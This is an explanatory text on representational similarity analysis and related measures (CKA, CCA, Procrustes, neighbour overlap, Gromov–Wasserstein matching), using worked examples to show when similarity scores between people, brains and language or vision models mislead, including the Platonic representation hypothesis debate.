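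The researcher next builds a dissimilarity matrix for each system, a table with the items along both sides and a distance in each cell. The distance between two patterns of activity is often 1 minus their correlation. It is 0 if the patterns rise and fall together, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are exact opposites. Every item is at distance 0 from itself, and every other distance appears twice, once on each side of the diagonal. The researcher therefore keeps only the upper triangle, writes it as a list, and correlates it with the list from the other system.

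Suppose Ann and Ben have each judged how different four things are from one another. The last column gives Ann's distances after swapping *dog* with *car* and *cat* with *bus*.

| Pair | Ann | Ben | Ann, labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog–cat | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| dog–car | 8 | 7 | 8 |
| dog–bus | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| cat–car | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| cat–bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| car–bus | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Nili and colleagues recommend correlating ranks, not the raw distances, because there is seldom reason to expect a straight-line relation between, say, a model's distances and a scanner's. The usual choice is Spearman's rho. Rank each list from smallest to largest, take the difference d between the two ranks of each pair, and compute

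ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (m(m² − 1))

where m is the number of pairs, here six. Ann's and Ben's ranks differ by one for four of the pairs and agree for the other two, so Σd² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/210, or .89.

Spearman's rho can mislead if a model predicts many equal distances, for example by treating all animals as equally far apart. Nili and colleagues simulated brain data from a known structure and found that two crude models of this kind scored higher on rho than the true structure. For such cases they recommend Kendall's τ_A, which compares the distances two at a time. Ann and Ben agree on which distance is larger in 13 of the 15 comparisons and disagree in 2, so their τ_A is (13 − 2)/15, or .73.

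Comparing Ann's original distances with her distances after the swap is like comparing her with someone who thinks of cars exactly as she thinks of dogs. Σd² is 10, and ρ is still .71. The swap puts every animal in the place of a vehicle but keeps the main feature of the structure, two close pairs that lie far from each other. A high correlation therefore doesn't show what the items refer to. The same swap in Ben's distances lowers his correlation with Ann only from .89 to .83.

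This is a numerical version of Fodor and Lepore's point. It also applies to a model trained on text, because the relations among its vectors don't link the vector for *dog* to dogs. The researcher makes that link by pairing the model's vector for *dog* with the person's representation of *dog* before computing the correlation.

### Testing the correlation

The six distances aren't independent observations, because each item is in three of them. If Ben finds buses strange, all three of his distances to *bus* will be large. The ordinary significance test for a correlation would therefore overstate the significance. Researchers usually correct for this by repeatedly shuffling the item labels in one matrix, moving whole rows and columns together, and recomputing the correlation each time. The p-value is the proportion of labellings that give a correlation at least as high as the original.

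Four labels can be arranged in only 24 ways. The true arrangement gives Ann and Ben .89 and no other reaches that figure, so the p-value is 1/24, or .042, the lowest possible with four labels. Nili and colleagues set the minimum for this test at seven items, which allow 5,040 arrangements, but their software requires 20 items.

Shuffling labels tests only whether the structures of the people studied are related. To generalize to other people, Nili and colleagues prefer to compute one correlation per person and test whether the correlations are reliably above zero. Their software does this by default if there are at least 12 people. Even a weak model can produce a significant result. In their simulation, all but one of a wide range of candidate models were significantly related to the data, including several with very small correlations, so they advise comparing several models with each other.

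### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model can't agree completely with two people who disagree with each other. The noise ceiling is the highest score it could reach given this disagreement. Since nobody has the perfect model, Nili and colleagues estimate an upper and a lower bound for this ceiling.

The upper bound is the mean correlation between each person's ranked distances and the average of everyone's. Ann's and Ben's average correlates .97 with each of them. No other set of distances could do better on average, but this figure is too high because the average includes the quirks of the people it is compared with. The lower bound is the mean correlation between each person's ranked distances and the average of everyone else's. With only two people, this is the correlation between Ann and Ben, .89. This figure is too low because an average over a few people is noisy. The ceiling for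 these data therefore lies between .89 and .97.

The ceiling is the highest average correlation with Ann and Ben that the data allow, here .9. A model that averages .6 misses something Ann and Ben share. If a model reaches .9, only better data could show what it still misses. If the ceiling were .3, a model scoring .28 would be doing about as well as the data allow, even though .28 is a low correlation.

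Ben might place *car* and *bus* closer together than Ann does because his attention wandered, or because he has always thought of them that way. The second possibility is idiosyncratic structure, the stable part of a person's similarity structure that others do not share. Both count as noise when researchers calculate the noise ceiling. A model can therefore reach the ceiling, and support the claim that word statistics match a group's average, while missing what is particular to each person. To separate stable differences from lapses of attention, researchers have to measure the same person more than once.

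### How researchers collect human matrices

The most direct method is to show people two items and ask for a rating. Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, used ratings from eight people who had judged how closely related the concepts were in all 2,211 pairs of 67 concepts. They asked language models the same question and entered the answers into matrices of the same form. This works even with models whose activations are secret, though it compares the two systems' answers, not their internal states.

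Ratings have two drawbacks. People use scales differently, so one person's 7 may be another's 5. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of items. THINGS, a collection of 1,854 object concepts with photographs, would require 1.7 million ratings from each person.

The THINGS judgments come from odd-one-out choices instead. A participant sees three pictures and picks the one that fits least well with the others. This requires no scale, and the third picture gives a context for comparing the other two. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) and *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) both use this collection of 4.7 million choices by about 12,000 people. The 1,854 objects form more than a billion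 possible triplets, so the collection covers less than half a percent of them. An algorithm fills the gaps by giving each object a vector and adjusting the vectors so that objects people often keep together have similar ones. The distances between these vectors make up the human matrix.

Each participant contributed fewer than 400 choices on average, far too few to build a matrix for each person, so the single resulting structure pools choices from thousands of people. Researchers can use it to test the group claim, but not the individual claim that word statistics match the representations of particular people.

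In a variant of the task, participants choose which of two items is more like a third. Studdiford and colleagues gave it to 77 language models, using 128 of the THINGS concepts. They calculated that about 26,900 answers would be enough to place the concepts in a 30-dimensional space, and collected 35,000 from each model.

In spatial arrangement, people drag items around a screen until the distances between them reflect how different the items seem. Placing 20 items yields 190 distances, so one person can produce a full matrix in a single session. However, four items that seem equally different from each other can't all be equally far apart on a flat screen, so researchers ask for several arrangements of different subsets and combine them.

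The choice of method affects the answer. Ogg and colleagues compared ratings of 55 words with distances derived from odd-one-out choices about pictures of the same things, and found a correlation of .73. Both datasets came from people, but different people did each task. A language model that correlates .7 with one dataset may be about as close to it as the other human dataset is.

### Other measures of alignment

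RSA is one of several common measures. They differ mainly in their invariances, which are the changes to a representation that don't affect the score. For example, a rotation-invariant measure gives a perfect score to a representation and a rotated copy of it.

Let X be a table with one row per item and one column per unit of the first system, and let Y be the corresponding table for the second system. We then subtract each column's average from its entries, so that both clouds of points are centred on zero. ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of X, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

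The test case has four items that form a square in the first system, at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). In the second system, the first coordinate is three times as large, so the items form a rectangle. The last column of the table gives each measure's score for comparing the square with the rectangle.

| Measure | Formula | Intuition | Changes it ignores | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Spearman) | ρ between the two lists of distances | Pairs fall in the same order of distance | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling; anything else that keeps the distances in order | .87 |
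| Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) | ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖) | Items have the same pattern of dot products | Shift, rotation, reflection, uniform rescaling | .78 |
| Canonical correlation (CCA) | Average of the squared canonical correlations | Weighted sums of units in one system track weighted sums in the other | Shift; any invertible linear transformation of either system | 1 |
| Procrustes distance | Smallest ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q | Misfit left after turning one cloud of points onto the other | Shift, rotation, reflection; also rescaling, if the fit allows it | R² = .80 |
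| Linear prediction | R² = 1 − ‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², with the best weights B | Share of X's variation that weighted sums of Y's units reproduce | Shift; any invertible linear transformation of Y; rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling of X | 1 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | Share of an item's k nearest neighbours common to both systems, averaged over items | Items have the same close company | Anything that keeps each item's k nearest neighbours | 1 (k = 2) |

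The canonical correlations in the third row come from finding the weighted sum of X's units and the weighted sum of Y's units that correlate most strongly, then repeating this with sums uncorrelated with those already found. The table gives Studdiford and colleagues' version of Procrustes distance. They rotate, shift and rescale the model's points to fit the human ones as closely as possible, and report the share of the human variation that the fitted points account for.

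The two arrangements count as identical by three of the measures and as noticeably different by the others. Whether the stretch matters depends on what the representation is used for. A later process that can weight each unit freely loses nothing when an axis is stretched, which is a reason to ignore the change. But a person who judges similarity by overall closeness would judge the rectangle differently from the square.

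Under the theorem in the previous section, the representations of two language models with identical predictions can differ by any invertible linear transformation. They are therefore guaranteed a perfect score by CCA and by linear prediction, but not by RSA or CKA. Studdiford and colleagues describe CKA as "invariant to linear transformations", which is too broad. CKA ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, but not stretches along one axis, which is why the stretched square scored .78.

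### How the measures are related

Linear CKA is the same quantity as the RV coefficient, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, and it is closely related to RSA. It equals the cosine between the two tables of dot products between items, XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Subtracting the average of each row and each column from a matrix of squared straight-line distances, then adding back the overall average, gives the table of dot products multiplied by −2. Linear CKA is therefore RSA with squared distances adjusted in this way and a cosine in place of the rank correlation.

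CKA, linear prediction and CCA also form a series, ordered by how much whitening they use. Whitening rescales a system so that its points spread equally in all directions and no two directions correlate. CKA whitens neither system. Whitening only the predictor, Y, turns ‖YᵀX‖² into the variation in X that linear prediction explains. Whitening both systems turns CKA into the average squared canonical correlation, if they have the same number of dimensions. More whitening gives more weight to directions in which the points vary little, which can help if those directions carry meaning and hurt if they carry noise.

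CKA and Procrustes distance both depend on the table YᵀX, whose entries record how strongly each unit of one system varies with each unit of the other. The table's singular values measure the strengths of the separate directions that the systems share. For the square and the rectangle they are 12 and 4. Procrustes distance depends on their sum, 16, and CKA on the sum of their squares, 144 + 16, so CKA gives more weight to the strongest shared direction. Nearest-neighbour overlap has no such exact relation to the other two measures, because it uses only which items are closest to each item, not how far away they are.

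The measures often agree about which models are most human-like. Studdiford and colleagues found that CKA and RSA scores were highly correlated with Procrustes R² across their models. But the same pair of systems can have a CKA of .78 and a CCA of 1, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

Unlike the other measures, linear prediction can give different results depending on which system is used to predict the other. Suppose a third system keeps only the first coordinate of the square. The square predicts this third system perfectly, but the third system can predict only half of the square's variation. A language model may therefore predict a brain region well simply because the model contains what the region contains and much more.

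Prediction involves fitting weights, and with as many units as items, the weights can fit any data. In *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception*, Bavaresco, Klarić and colleagues (2026) predict the activity of each voxel from language models' vectors for image descriptions. They use ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, and score the predictions on images they left out of the fitting. They also run RSA on the same data, with permutation tests and noise ceilings, to test whether the spaces match without reweighting.

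RSA has no weights to fit, but researchers can still inflate its score by accident if they choose the best-matching of a network's many layers after looking at the results. Mehta and Bonner avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of images and reporting its score on another. More serious problems can remain even then. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, for example, trace contradictory findings about networks and primate vision to mistaken inferences from RSA.

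### Matching without labels

All the measures so far need to know which item in one system goes with which item in the other. Unsupervised alignment leaves this information out and tries to work out the pairing from the two similarity structures alone. The main technique for this is Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport. Optimal transport began as the problem of moving piles of earth into holes with the least effort, which requires knowing the distance from each pile to each hole. But there is no distance between a point in Ann's mind and a point in Ben's. The Gromov–Wasserstein version compares distances within one system to distances within the other, and looks for the plan T that minimizes the total mismatch:

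GW = min over T of Σ (D_ik − D′_jl)² T_ij T_kl

Here D_ik is the distance between items i and k in the first system, and D′_jl is the distance between items j and l in the second. T_ij is the share of item i that the plan assigns to item j, and the sum runs over all combinations of i, j, k and l. The shares must use up every item in both systems. If the plan assigns *dog* to one item and *cat* to another, any difference between the distance from *dog* to *cat* in the first system and the distance between those two items in the second adds to the sum.

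With four items, one can try all 24 one-to-one matchings. The squared differences over the six pairs add up to 4 for the correct matching between Ann and Ben, and to 6 for each of the next-best two, which both match every animal with a vehicle. The procedure therefore gets all four items right, but by a small margin. With 20 items there are more than two quintillion matchings, too many to try. A computer instead starts from many random plans, improves each one step by step, and keeps the one with the lowest total. The plan can change gradually because an item can be divided among several partners. This search isn't guaranteed to find the best plan, so a failure may be due to the search.

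The researcher restores the labels only after the matching is done, then counts how many items the plan matched with their true counterparts. With n items, random matching would get one right on average, a rate of 1/n.

Unsupervised alignment is a stricter test than RSA because RSA uses the correct pairing from the start. Ann's structure and its swapped version had a correlation of .71, which looks like a fairly good match. Unsupervised alignment fits the two structures together perfectly by pairing *dog* with *car* and *cat* with *bus*, but checking the labels shows that all four items are paired incorrectly.

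The difference can be much larger with more items. Suppose there are ten animals and ten vehicles, and both people put any two things of the same kind at distance 1 and any two of different kinds at distance 9. Their matrices are identical, so the RSA score is 1. But any animal can be swapped with any other animal, any vehicle with any other vehicle, and all the animals with all the vehicles, so about 26 trillion matchings fit perfectly. One picked at random would get an average of one item in 20 right, the same as guessing. The perfect correlation reflects only the division into two kinds. Matching items correctly without labels requires each item to have a distinctive position among the others.

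If a plan recovers most of the true pairs among many items, the two systems must share a good deal of fine structure. Failing to recover any pairs doesn't show that the systems differ, because they may share a structure so regular that its parts can't be told apart.

### The inverted spectrum

Colour is the best-known case of a structure that might be too regular. In 1690 John Locke considered whether a violet might produce in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produced in another's. In the modern version, called the inverted spectrum, Ben experiences red things the way Ann experiences green things, and vice versa. Both learned the word *red* from tomatoes, so they both call tomatoes red and neither notices the difference.

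Suppose red, yellow, green and blue lie at the corners of a square in Ann's mind, in that order, with neighbouring colours 1 apart and opposite colours 1.41 apart. Ben's square is the same except that red and green are exchanged. The exchange reflects the square and leaves every distance unchanged, so Ben's distance matrix is identical to Ann's and RSA gives a score of 1. Unsupervised alignment finds the correct matching, but also seven others that fit equally well, because a square has eight rotations and reflections that map it onto itself. No method that uses only the distances can distinguish the correct matching from the others or detect that Ben's colours are inverted.

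An inversion can be detected if the structure is lopsided. If red and yellow are 1.2 apart in Ann's mind and everything else is as before, then green and yellow are 1.2 apart for an inverted Ben. Only two matchings now fit perfectly, and they pair Ann's red with Ben's green or yellow, not with his red. The RSA correlation would be somewhat lower, but it wouldn't show why. Researchers have applied unsupervised alignment to human colour judgments to find out whether they are lopsided enough for this to work.

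Even a perfect match between asymmetric structures would leave part of Locke's question open. The distances come from judgments or brain activity, and two people's distances could in principle all match while their experiences differed in some way that affects no comparison. Taniguchi and colleagues address this by assuming that relations among patterns of neural activity correspond to relations among experiences. They call this a working hypothesis and grant that the real connection is probably far more complicated, since large changes in the brain do not always bring straightforward changes in experience.

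## When a similarity score misleads

A program that only counts letters can agree closely with a person's judgments of meaning. Suppose Ann judges *dog*, *cat*, *tractor* and *bicycle*, and gives the same six distances she gave earlier for *dog*, *cat*, *car* and *bus*. The program takes the difference between two words' lengths as their distance, so *dog* and *cat* are 0 apart, as are *tractor* and *bicycle*, and every other pair is 4 apart. Its rank correlation with Ann is .83, not far below the .89 between Ann and Ben.

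The coincidence is easy to recognize here because we know how the program works. But researchers who compare a brain with a large network usually don't know which features of the items either system responds to, so a similar coincidence would be harder for them to recognize.

### Different features, same structure

Two systems can respond to different features and still have matching dissimilarity matrices if those features vary together across the chosen items. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*.

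Their simplest case uses points on a plane. One system compares points by straight-line distance, and the other by the angle between them as seen from the origin. The researchers drew one cluster of points around (1, 8) and another around (8, 1). The centres are far apart by both measures, with a distance of 9.9 and a cosine of .25. The two systems' matrices correlated strongly. The researchers then drew clusters around (1, 1) and (8, 8). These centres are also 9.9 apart but lie in the same direction from the origin, with a cosine of 1. The correlation was now low, although neither system had changed.

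The next study used networks that sort photographs into ten categories, such as ships and dogs. One network learned from ordinary photographs. For the others, the researchers added a single pixel to every photograph, at a position that depended on the category. These networks learned to rely on the pixel alone, sorting perfectly with it and little better than chance without it.

For one of these networks, a computer search chose pixel positions whose distances from each other correlated above .9 with the ordinary network's distances between categories. On photographs with the pixel, this network's RSA score with the ordinary network was about as high as the score between two ordinary networks. The score was much lower when the positions followed an unrelated or reversed layout.

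Similarity scores can also mislead when networks are compared with real brains. Dujmović and colleagues used recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images. The recordings came from the inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in recognizing objects. A network that relied only on a small white patch in each image scored as similar to the recordings as a network trained on natural images did.

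Such coincidences can occur even when no one fits the pixel positions to brain data. In the last study, the researchers placed the pixels by hand according to an ordinary hierarchy, with animate things closer to each other than to inanimate things, and faces closer to faces than to bodies. Networks trained on these images matched recordings from human inferior temporal cortex as well as a network trained on natural images did. Networks trained on images with randomly placed pixels matched them significantly less well. Most realistic sets of items have a hierarchy like this. Dogs resemble cats more than they resemble ships in shape, colour and texture, so a system that uses any one of these features could look similar to a system that uses another.

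The same could happen with words. A text model might put *cow* near *pig* because both words appear in farming reports, while a person groups them because both are large four-legged mammals. The distances would match even though the person's way of grouping animals did not produce the text.

These studies don't show that such confounds produced any published result. To show that, someone would have to find the feature responsible, which is hard because every photograph has many features. Dujmović and colleagues say they are criticizing the inference from a high score to a shared mechanism, not RSA itself.

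### How much two broad categories can do

Two people's matrices correlate strongly even if they agree on nothing but the division between ten animals and ten vehicles. Suppose both people put every pair of the same kind closer together than any mixed pair, but their finer distances are unrelated. Of the 190 pairs, 90 are of the same kind and 100 are mixed, so the expected rank correlation is .75. The expected correlation is zero within the animal pairs, within the vehicle pairs and within the mixed pairs.

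In *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space*, Cox, Rogers and colleagues (2024) tested how far this affects brain research. They built a matrix from the features that people list for 100 things, half animate and half inanimate. One component, which mainly separated the animate from the inanimate, accounted for 81.1% of the variation. The next two, which distinguished kinds of animals and kinds of objects, accounted for only 4.4% and 4.0%.

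They then simulated a brain region with 24 measuring points, half of them pure noise. When the other 12 encoded only whether a thing was animate, the region's correlation with the full matrix was robust at all 11 levels of noise. A region that encoded only the second or third component correlated only weakly, and the correlation disappeared as the noise increased. A region that encoded all three components correlated no more strongly than the one that encoded only animacy. RSA can therefore give a high score to a region that encodes only a coarse distinction, and it can miss finer information.

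This explains a puzzling result from electrodes on the surface of the anterior temporal lobe, a region that many researchers consider central to word meaning. The recorded patterns matched two matrices equally well: a full semantic matrix and one that only separated animate from inanimate items. Cox and colleagues reanalysed the recordings with a method that predicts each item's position on each component separately, and found graded distinctions among the animate items and among the inanimate ones.

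Using a different method, Mehta and Bonner also found that broad categories influence similarity scores. They trained hundreds of image networks to sort pictures into 2 to 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. Networks trained on eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network's RSA score with human and macaque visual cortex. The networks trained on broad classes also matched the THINGS similarity judgments more closely than any other model tested, including much larger ones.

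Human vision may be organized around broad distinctions, or RSA scores may depend mostly on getting broad distinctions right. The results for visual cortex favour the first explanation, since they also held when Mehta and Bonner predicted brain responses with fitted weights. Broad classes based on raw pixel values didn't work, so coarseness alone isn't enough. But the comparison with people's similarity judgments used RSA, so the second explanation remains plausible there.

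Even without categories, a distance matrix provides less evidence than the same number of independent measurements would. Suppose each of 20 items has an oddness value, and the distance between two items is the sum of their values. The correlation between two such matrices, with 190 distances each, exactly equals the correlation between the two lists of 20 oddness values. With 190 independent numbers, a correlation beyond ±.14 is significant at the 5% level, but with 20 it has to be beyond ±.44. Someone who applied the ordinary test to the 190 distances would therefore find a significant relation between unrelated systems more than half the time. To avoid this error, researchers test significance by shuffling the item labels.

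Shared noise can create a match too. *Erratum* (2022), a correction to an article on connections between brain regions, includes a simulation of two regions whose matrices correlated at −.22. Adding the same signal to both regions' responses raised the correlation to .84.

### Rankings that change with the measure

In 2024 Soni, Srivastava and colleagues applied the common measures to several brain datasets and a range of models. According to a later revision of the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (2023), the results were inconsistent enough to undermine some of the field's conclusions about which networks resemble the brain. Soni and colleagues concluded that researchers often chose a measure because others used it or because it was mathematically elegant, rather than because it suited their question.

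Cloos and colleagues, in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024), found the same problem when comparing task-trained networks with recordings from monkeys. The choice of measure affected which networks looked most like the monkeys' brains. It also affected whether the networks scored higher or lower than two baselines, which the researchers had made by modifying the recordings.

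Scores based on brain activity can also conflict with scores based on behaviour. In *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, Ahlert and colleagues compared the two kinds of score across the vision models on Brain-Score, a public leaderboard. The correlations were low and sometimes negative, so a model's rank on one kind poorly predicted its rank on the other.

To choose between measures, researchers need a standard outside the measures themselves. Several recent benchmarks supply one, but they use different standards:

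- *ReSi* (2024) is a collection of 14 network designs, each trained ten times on datasets of images, text or graphs. Some of its tests check whether networks with more similar representations also have more similar accuracy or outputs. *From Layers to Networks* uses it to compare new measures with 24 existing ones, and describes performance as "very task-dependent".
- Bo and colleagues, in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024), tested eight measures by how well they tracked differences in networks' behaviour. Procrustes distance and linear CKA did best, and linear prediction was only moderately good.
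- *Measuring the Measures* (2025) asks whether a measure groups networks of the same family together. Measures that allow less adjustment before comparing two systems did this better. But the test assumes that families really do differ inside, which may not always be true.

The last two results both count against flexible fitting. Avitan and Golan (2025) tested it more directly in *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* with a model-recovery study, in which researchers generate artificial data from a known model and check whether the comparison identifies that model. They used 20 vision models, which they had first fitted to 4.5 million of the THINGS odd-one-out choices. The best-fitting model was not always the one that had generated the data.

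*Mind over metrics*, a reply to sceptics in The Transmitter, points out that many popular measures are closely related, so when two of them give different results, researchers can often work out which property of the data is responsible.

### Small differences that matter

Two systems can have a high similarity score even when one lacks an important distinction that the other makes. In an invented example, four mushrooms differ greatly in size and slightly in gill colour, and the colour distinguishes the poisonous ones from the edible ones. In Ann's mind they are the corners of a rectangle, at (3, 1), (3, −1), (−3, 1) and (−3, −1), with size along the long side and colour along the short side. A second system registers only size, so it has two points, each shared by a poisonous and an edible mushroom.

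The CKA between Ann's representation and this system's is .99, because the system has lost only colour, which accounts for a tenth of the variation in Ann's representation, and CKA gives extra weight to the stronger direction. The Procrustes R² is .90 and the RSA score is .87. No one could tell from these scores that the system shouldn't be trusted to cook dinner.

Cloos and colleagues studied the same problem by gradually adjusting artificial data to make it more similar to recordings from five monkey experiments. They tested how high the similarity score could get while the data still failed to encode the variables that mattered for the animals' tasks. The results for CKA and linear regression differed from those for a version of Procrustes distance. They also found that what counts as a good score depends on the measure and the dataset, so a score of .8 has no fixed meaning.

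A remedy is to compare only the part of each representation that is relevant to a particular decision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) does this for pairs of categories, such as boats and cars.

1. In each system, find the direction that best separates boats from cars.
2. Record how far each image lies along this direction. This number, the decision variable, measures how boat-like or car-like the system's response to the image is.
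3. Within each category, correlate one system's decision variables with the other's.
4. Correct for noise by splitting each system's neurons or units into halves, and dividing the correlation between systems by the correlation between halves of the same system.
5. Average over all the categories and pairs.

To score well, two systems have to agree on which boats look most like cars, not just separate boats from cars, because the correlation is calculated within a category.

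Two macaques scored .57 with each other, while 43 networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, averaged .29 with the macaques. The more accurate networks matched the macaques less well, with a correlation of −.70 between accuracy and score. Training on larger collections did not close the gap. Neither did training networks to resist deliberately misleading images, although it made the networks much more like each other.

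The .57 comes from only two macaques, which looked at the pictures but did not sort them. The method also assumes that the brain uses the best possible linear readout of its activity. A low score is still informative because it means different images are hard for the two systems to classify, even when both can separate the categories.

### Do larger models converge?

The most discussed claim based on similarity scores comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues' *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They found that the more capable language and vision models were, the more similarly they arranged matching texts and images, and suggested that such models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They similarly attributed the resemblance between networks and brains to both having to extract the structure of the same world.

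In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that two features of large models raise similarity scores even when the models' representations have nothing in common.

A similarity score can mislead because of width, the number of units in a layer. When there are more units than items, chance alone produces substantial apparent agreement. For two systems of independent random numbers, both of width d, CKA on n items is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 items, that is about .2 for 256 units, .5 for 1,024 units and .8 for 4,096 units. The units of real networks vary together, which usually makes the effect smaller. Neighbour overlap hardly has this problem. With ten neighbours per item, chance agreement is 10/1,023, or about 1%, at any width.

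Depth, the number of layers in a model, can also inflate a similarity score. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 12-layer and a 24-layer model have 288 pairs of layers to compare, any of which could score high by chance, and deeper models have more.

#### How the calibration works

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a procedure that works for any measure.

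1. Compute the score for the true pairing of items. If the plan is to report the best pair of layers, find that best score.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that each text is paired with a random image. Use the same shuffle in all the model's layers, and repeat the whole of step 1, including the search for the best layers.
3. Do this many times, for instance 200.
4. Put the true score and the shuffled scores in order, and find the score at the 95% mark. This is the threshold τ.
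5. Report (score − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if the score is below the threshold.

A perfect match still scores 1 after calibration. Suppose two small models score .30 with a threshold of .12, while two large ones score .60 with a threshold of .50. The large models' raw score is twice as high, but both pairs have a calibrated score of about .20.

Researchers use the same shuffling to test whether an RSA score is significant. Here it also sets the scale's zero point, which makes models of different sizes comparable.

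Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to 204 pairs of language and vision models, using 1,024 images with matching texts. Calibration lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA and its language model's capability from .86 to .45. With Procrustes distance in place of CKA, the correlation fell from .89 to .39, and with neighbour overlap it stayed near .85. Comparisons between language models and video models gave the same pattern.

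Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are near which, but not on the overall geometry. Even among nearby items, they found that distances did not match across models. They call their conclusion the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since models with the same full geometry would also have the same neighbours. Some global trend may remain, since a correlation of .45 is not zero, and they claim only to have found little evidence for one.

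Calibration with ordinary shuffling doesn't remove the effect of broad categories. In the animals and vehicles example, ordinary shuffling mixes the two categories and gives correlations near zero, so the score of .75 would look like real agreement. If the researcher shuffles animals only among animals and vehicles only among vehicles, the shuffled scores also average .75, so the original score shows no agreement beyond the two categories. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped items require this kind of restricted shuffle.

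#### Structure or distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) accepts the calibration but disputes the conclusion. CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways. It is global rather than local, and it depends on the sizes of distances, which neighbour overlap ignores. Comparing the two measures therefore can't show which difference matters.

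Comparing the models therefore required a global measure that doesn't depend on the sizes of distances. The measure starts with all the items unconnected, links the two closest, and keeps adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups until everything is connected. For 1,024 items, this takes 1,023 links. The score is the share of these links that two models have in common.

On the same 204 pairs, this score also rose with capability after calibration. Every pair scored significantly above chance, and the score had a rank correlation of .968 with neighbour overlap.

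You and colleagues then made both measures sensitive to distance. They gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / t)

where a smaller t is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the link keeps a weight of .91 at t = 1, but only .39 at t = 0.1. The average neighbour score fell to 85.6% of its original value at t = 1, 39.2% at t = 0.1 and 5.8% at t = 0.01. The global score fell almost in parallel, to 83.0%, 34.9% and 5.5%.

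The scores were bound to drop, because the weights can only lower them, and at t = 0.01 even a 1% difference in distance removes most of a link's weight. The scores also rose less with capability as the test became stricter, which is more informative than the drop itself. The local and global scores differed clearly only at the strictest settings. At t = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were still significant by the local measure and 40.2% by the global one.

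The two 2026 papers thus agree on most of the facts. Raw scores exaggerate convergence, and capable models increasingly place the same items close together, but the distances between items match much less well. The papers differ on whether the similarity extends beyond each item's immediate neighbours. You and colleagues say it does, but their evidence is weaker than the word "global" suggests. The connecting network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of its links are nearest-neighbour links. This alone would make the new score track neighbour overlap. You and colleagues acknowledge that they measure only one kind of global structure.

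*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) gives some independent support for the view that structure matters more than exact distance. Across 91 pairs of models, calibrated RSA and neighbour overlap rose with capability (rank correlations of .68 and .40), but CKA did not (−.38). RSA covers all the distances, not only the short ones, and usually compares their order rather than their size.

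Some of the vision models were trained on images without labels or captions, yet they shared more neighbours with the language models than expected by chance. Part of the structure in text can therefore be learned from pictures alone, which fits the shared-world explanation of why word statistics match human judgments. Speakers could still contribute to that match, since the agreement between the models is only partial, and people chose what to photograph and which texts to pair with the pictures.

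### Whether a system uses the structure

A language model might arrange the months in a circle even if it answers questions about dates from memorized phrases. A researcher could see the circle, but it would play no role in the answers. Structure that a system never uses isn't an internal representation, no matter how closely it matches structure in another system.

Every measure discussed so far compares patterns of activity or the choices one could derive from them. To find out whether a system uses a pattern, researchers have to change the pattern and see whether the system's behaviour changes accordingly. Predicting the system's activity accurately can't replace this test. *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain* describes a case in which the networks that best predicted recordings from a brain circuit did not match key properties of that circuit.

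The most radical defense of similarity scores is that a representation is only its relations to other representations, so two systems with the same similarity structure represent things in the same way by definition. On this view, the mimic effect is not a mistake. But a defender would have to accept that the letter-counting program represents *dog* and *tractor* much as Ann does. The match also depends on which words are on the list. If *elephant* were added, the program would place it closer to *tractor* than to *dog* because it has eight letters.

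In practice, similarity scores tend to track behaviour. Besides the results of Bo and colleagues, *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) reports consistent trends between the CKA of two language models and how they behave when they interact, across all four versions of CKA tested. This is good evidence that artificial networks with similar geometry often function similarly, but it is weaker evidence about a network and a person, because they differ in far more ways.

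A low score can also mislead. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict*, fitting a weight to each feature of a vision network improved the RSA match with human inferior temporal cortex by 124%. The networks may have contained the right features in the wrong proportions. However, Avitan and Golan's results suggest that such fitting can also hide real differences between models.

### Checks for a sound comparison

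For a comparison between people and a model trained on text, these problems suggest the following checks:

- **Try simple rivals first.** Build matrices from word length, word frequency and category membership. If one of them matches people as well as the model does, the model's score is no evidence of finer knowledge.
- **Look inside categories.** Report the score among animals alone and among vehicles alone, and shuffle labels within categories when testing it.
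- **Choose items that separate the explanations.** Dujmović and colleagues recommend varied datasets and controlled experiments, including items on which the competing models make different predictions.
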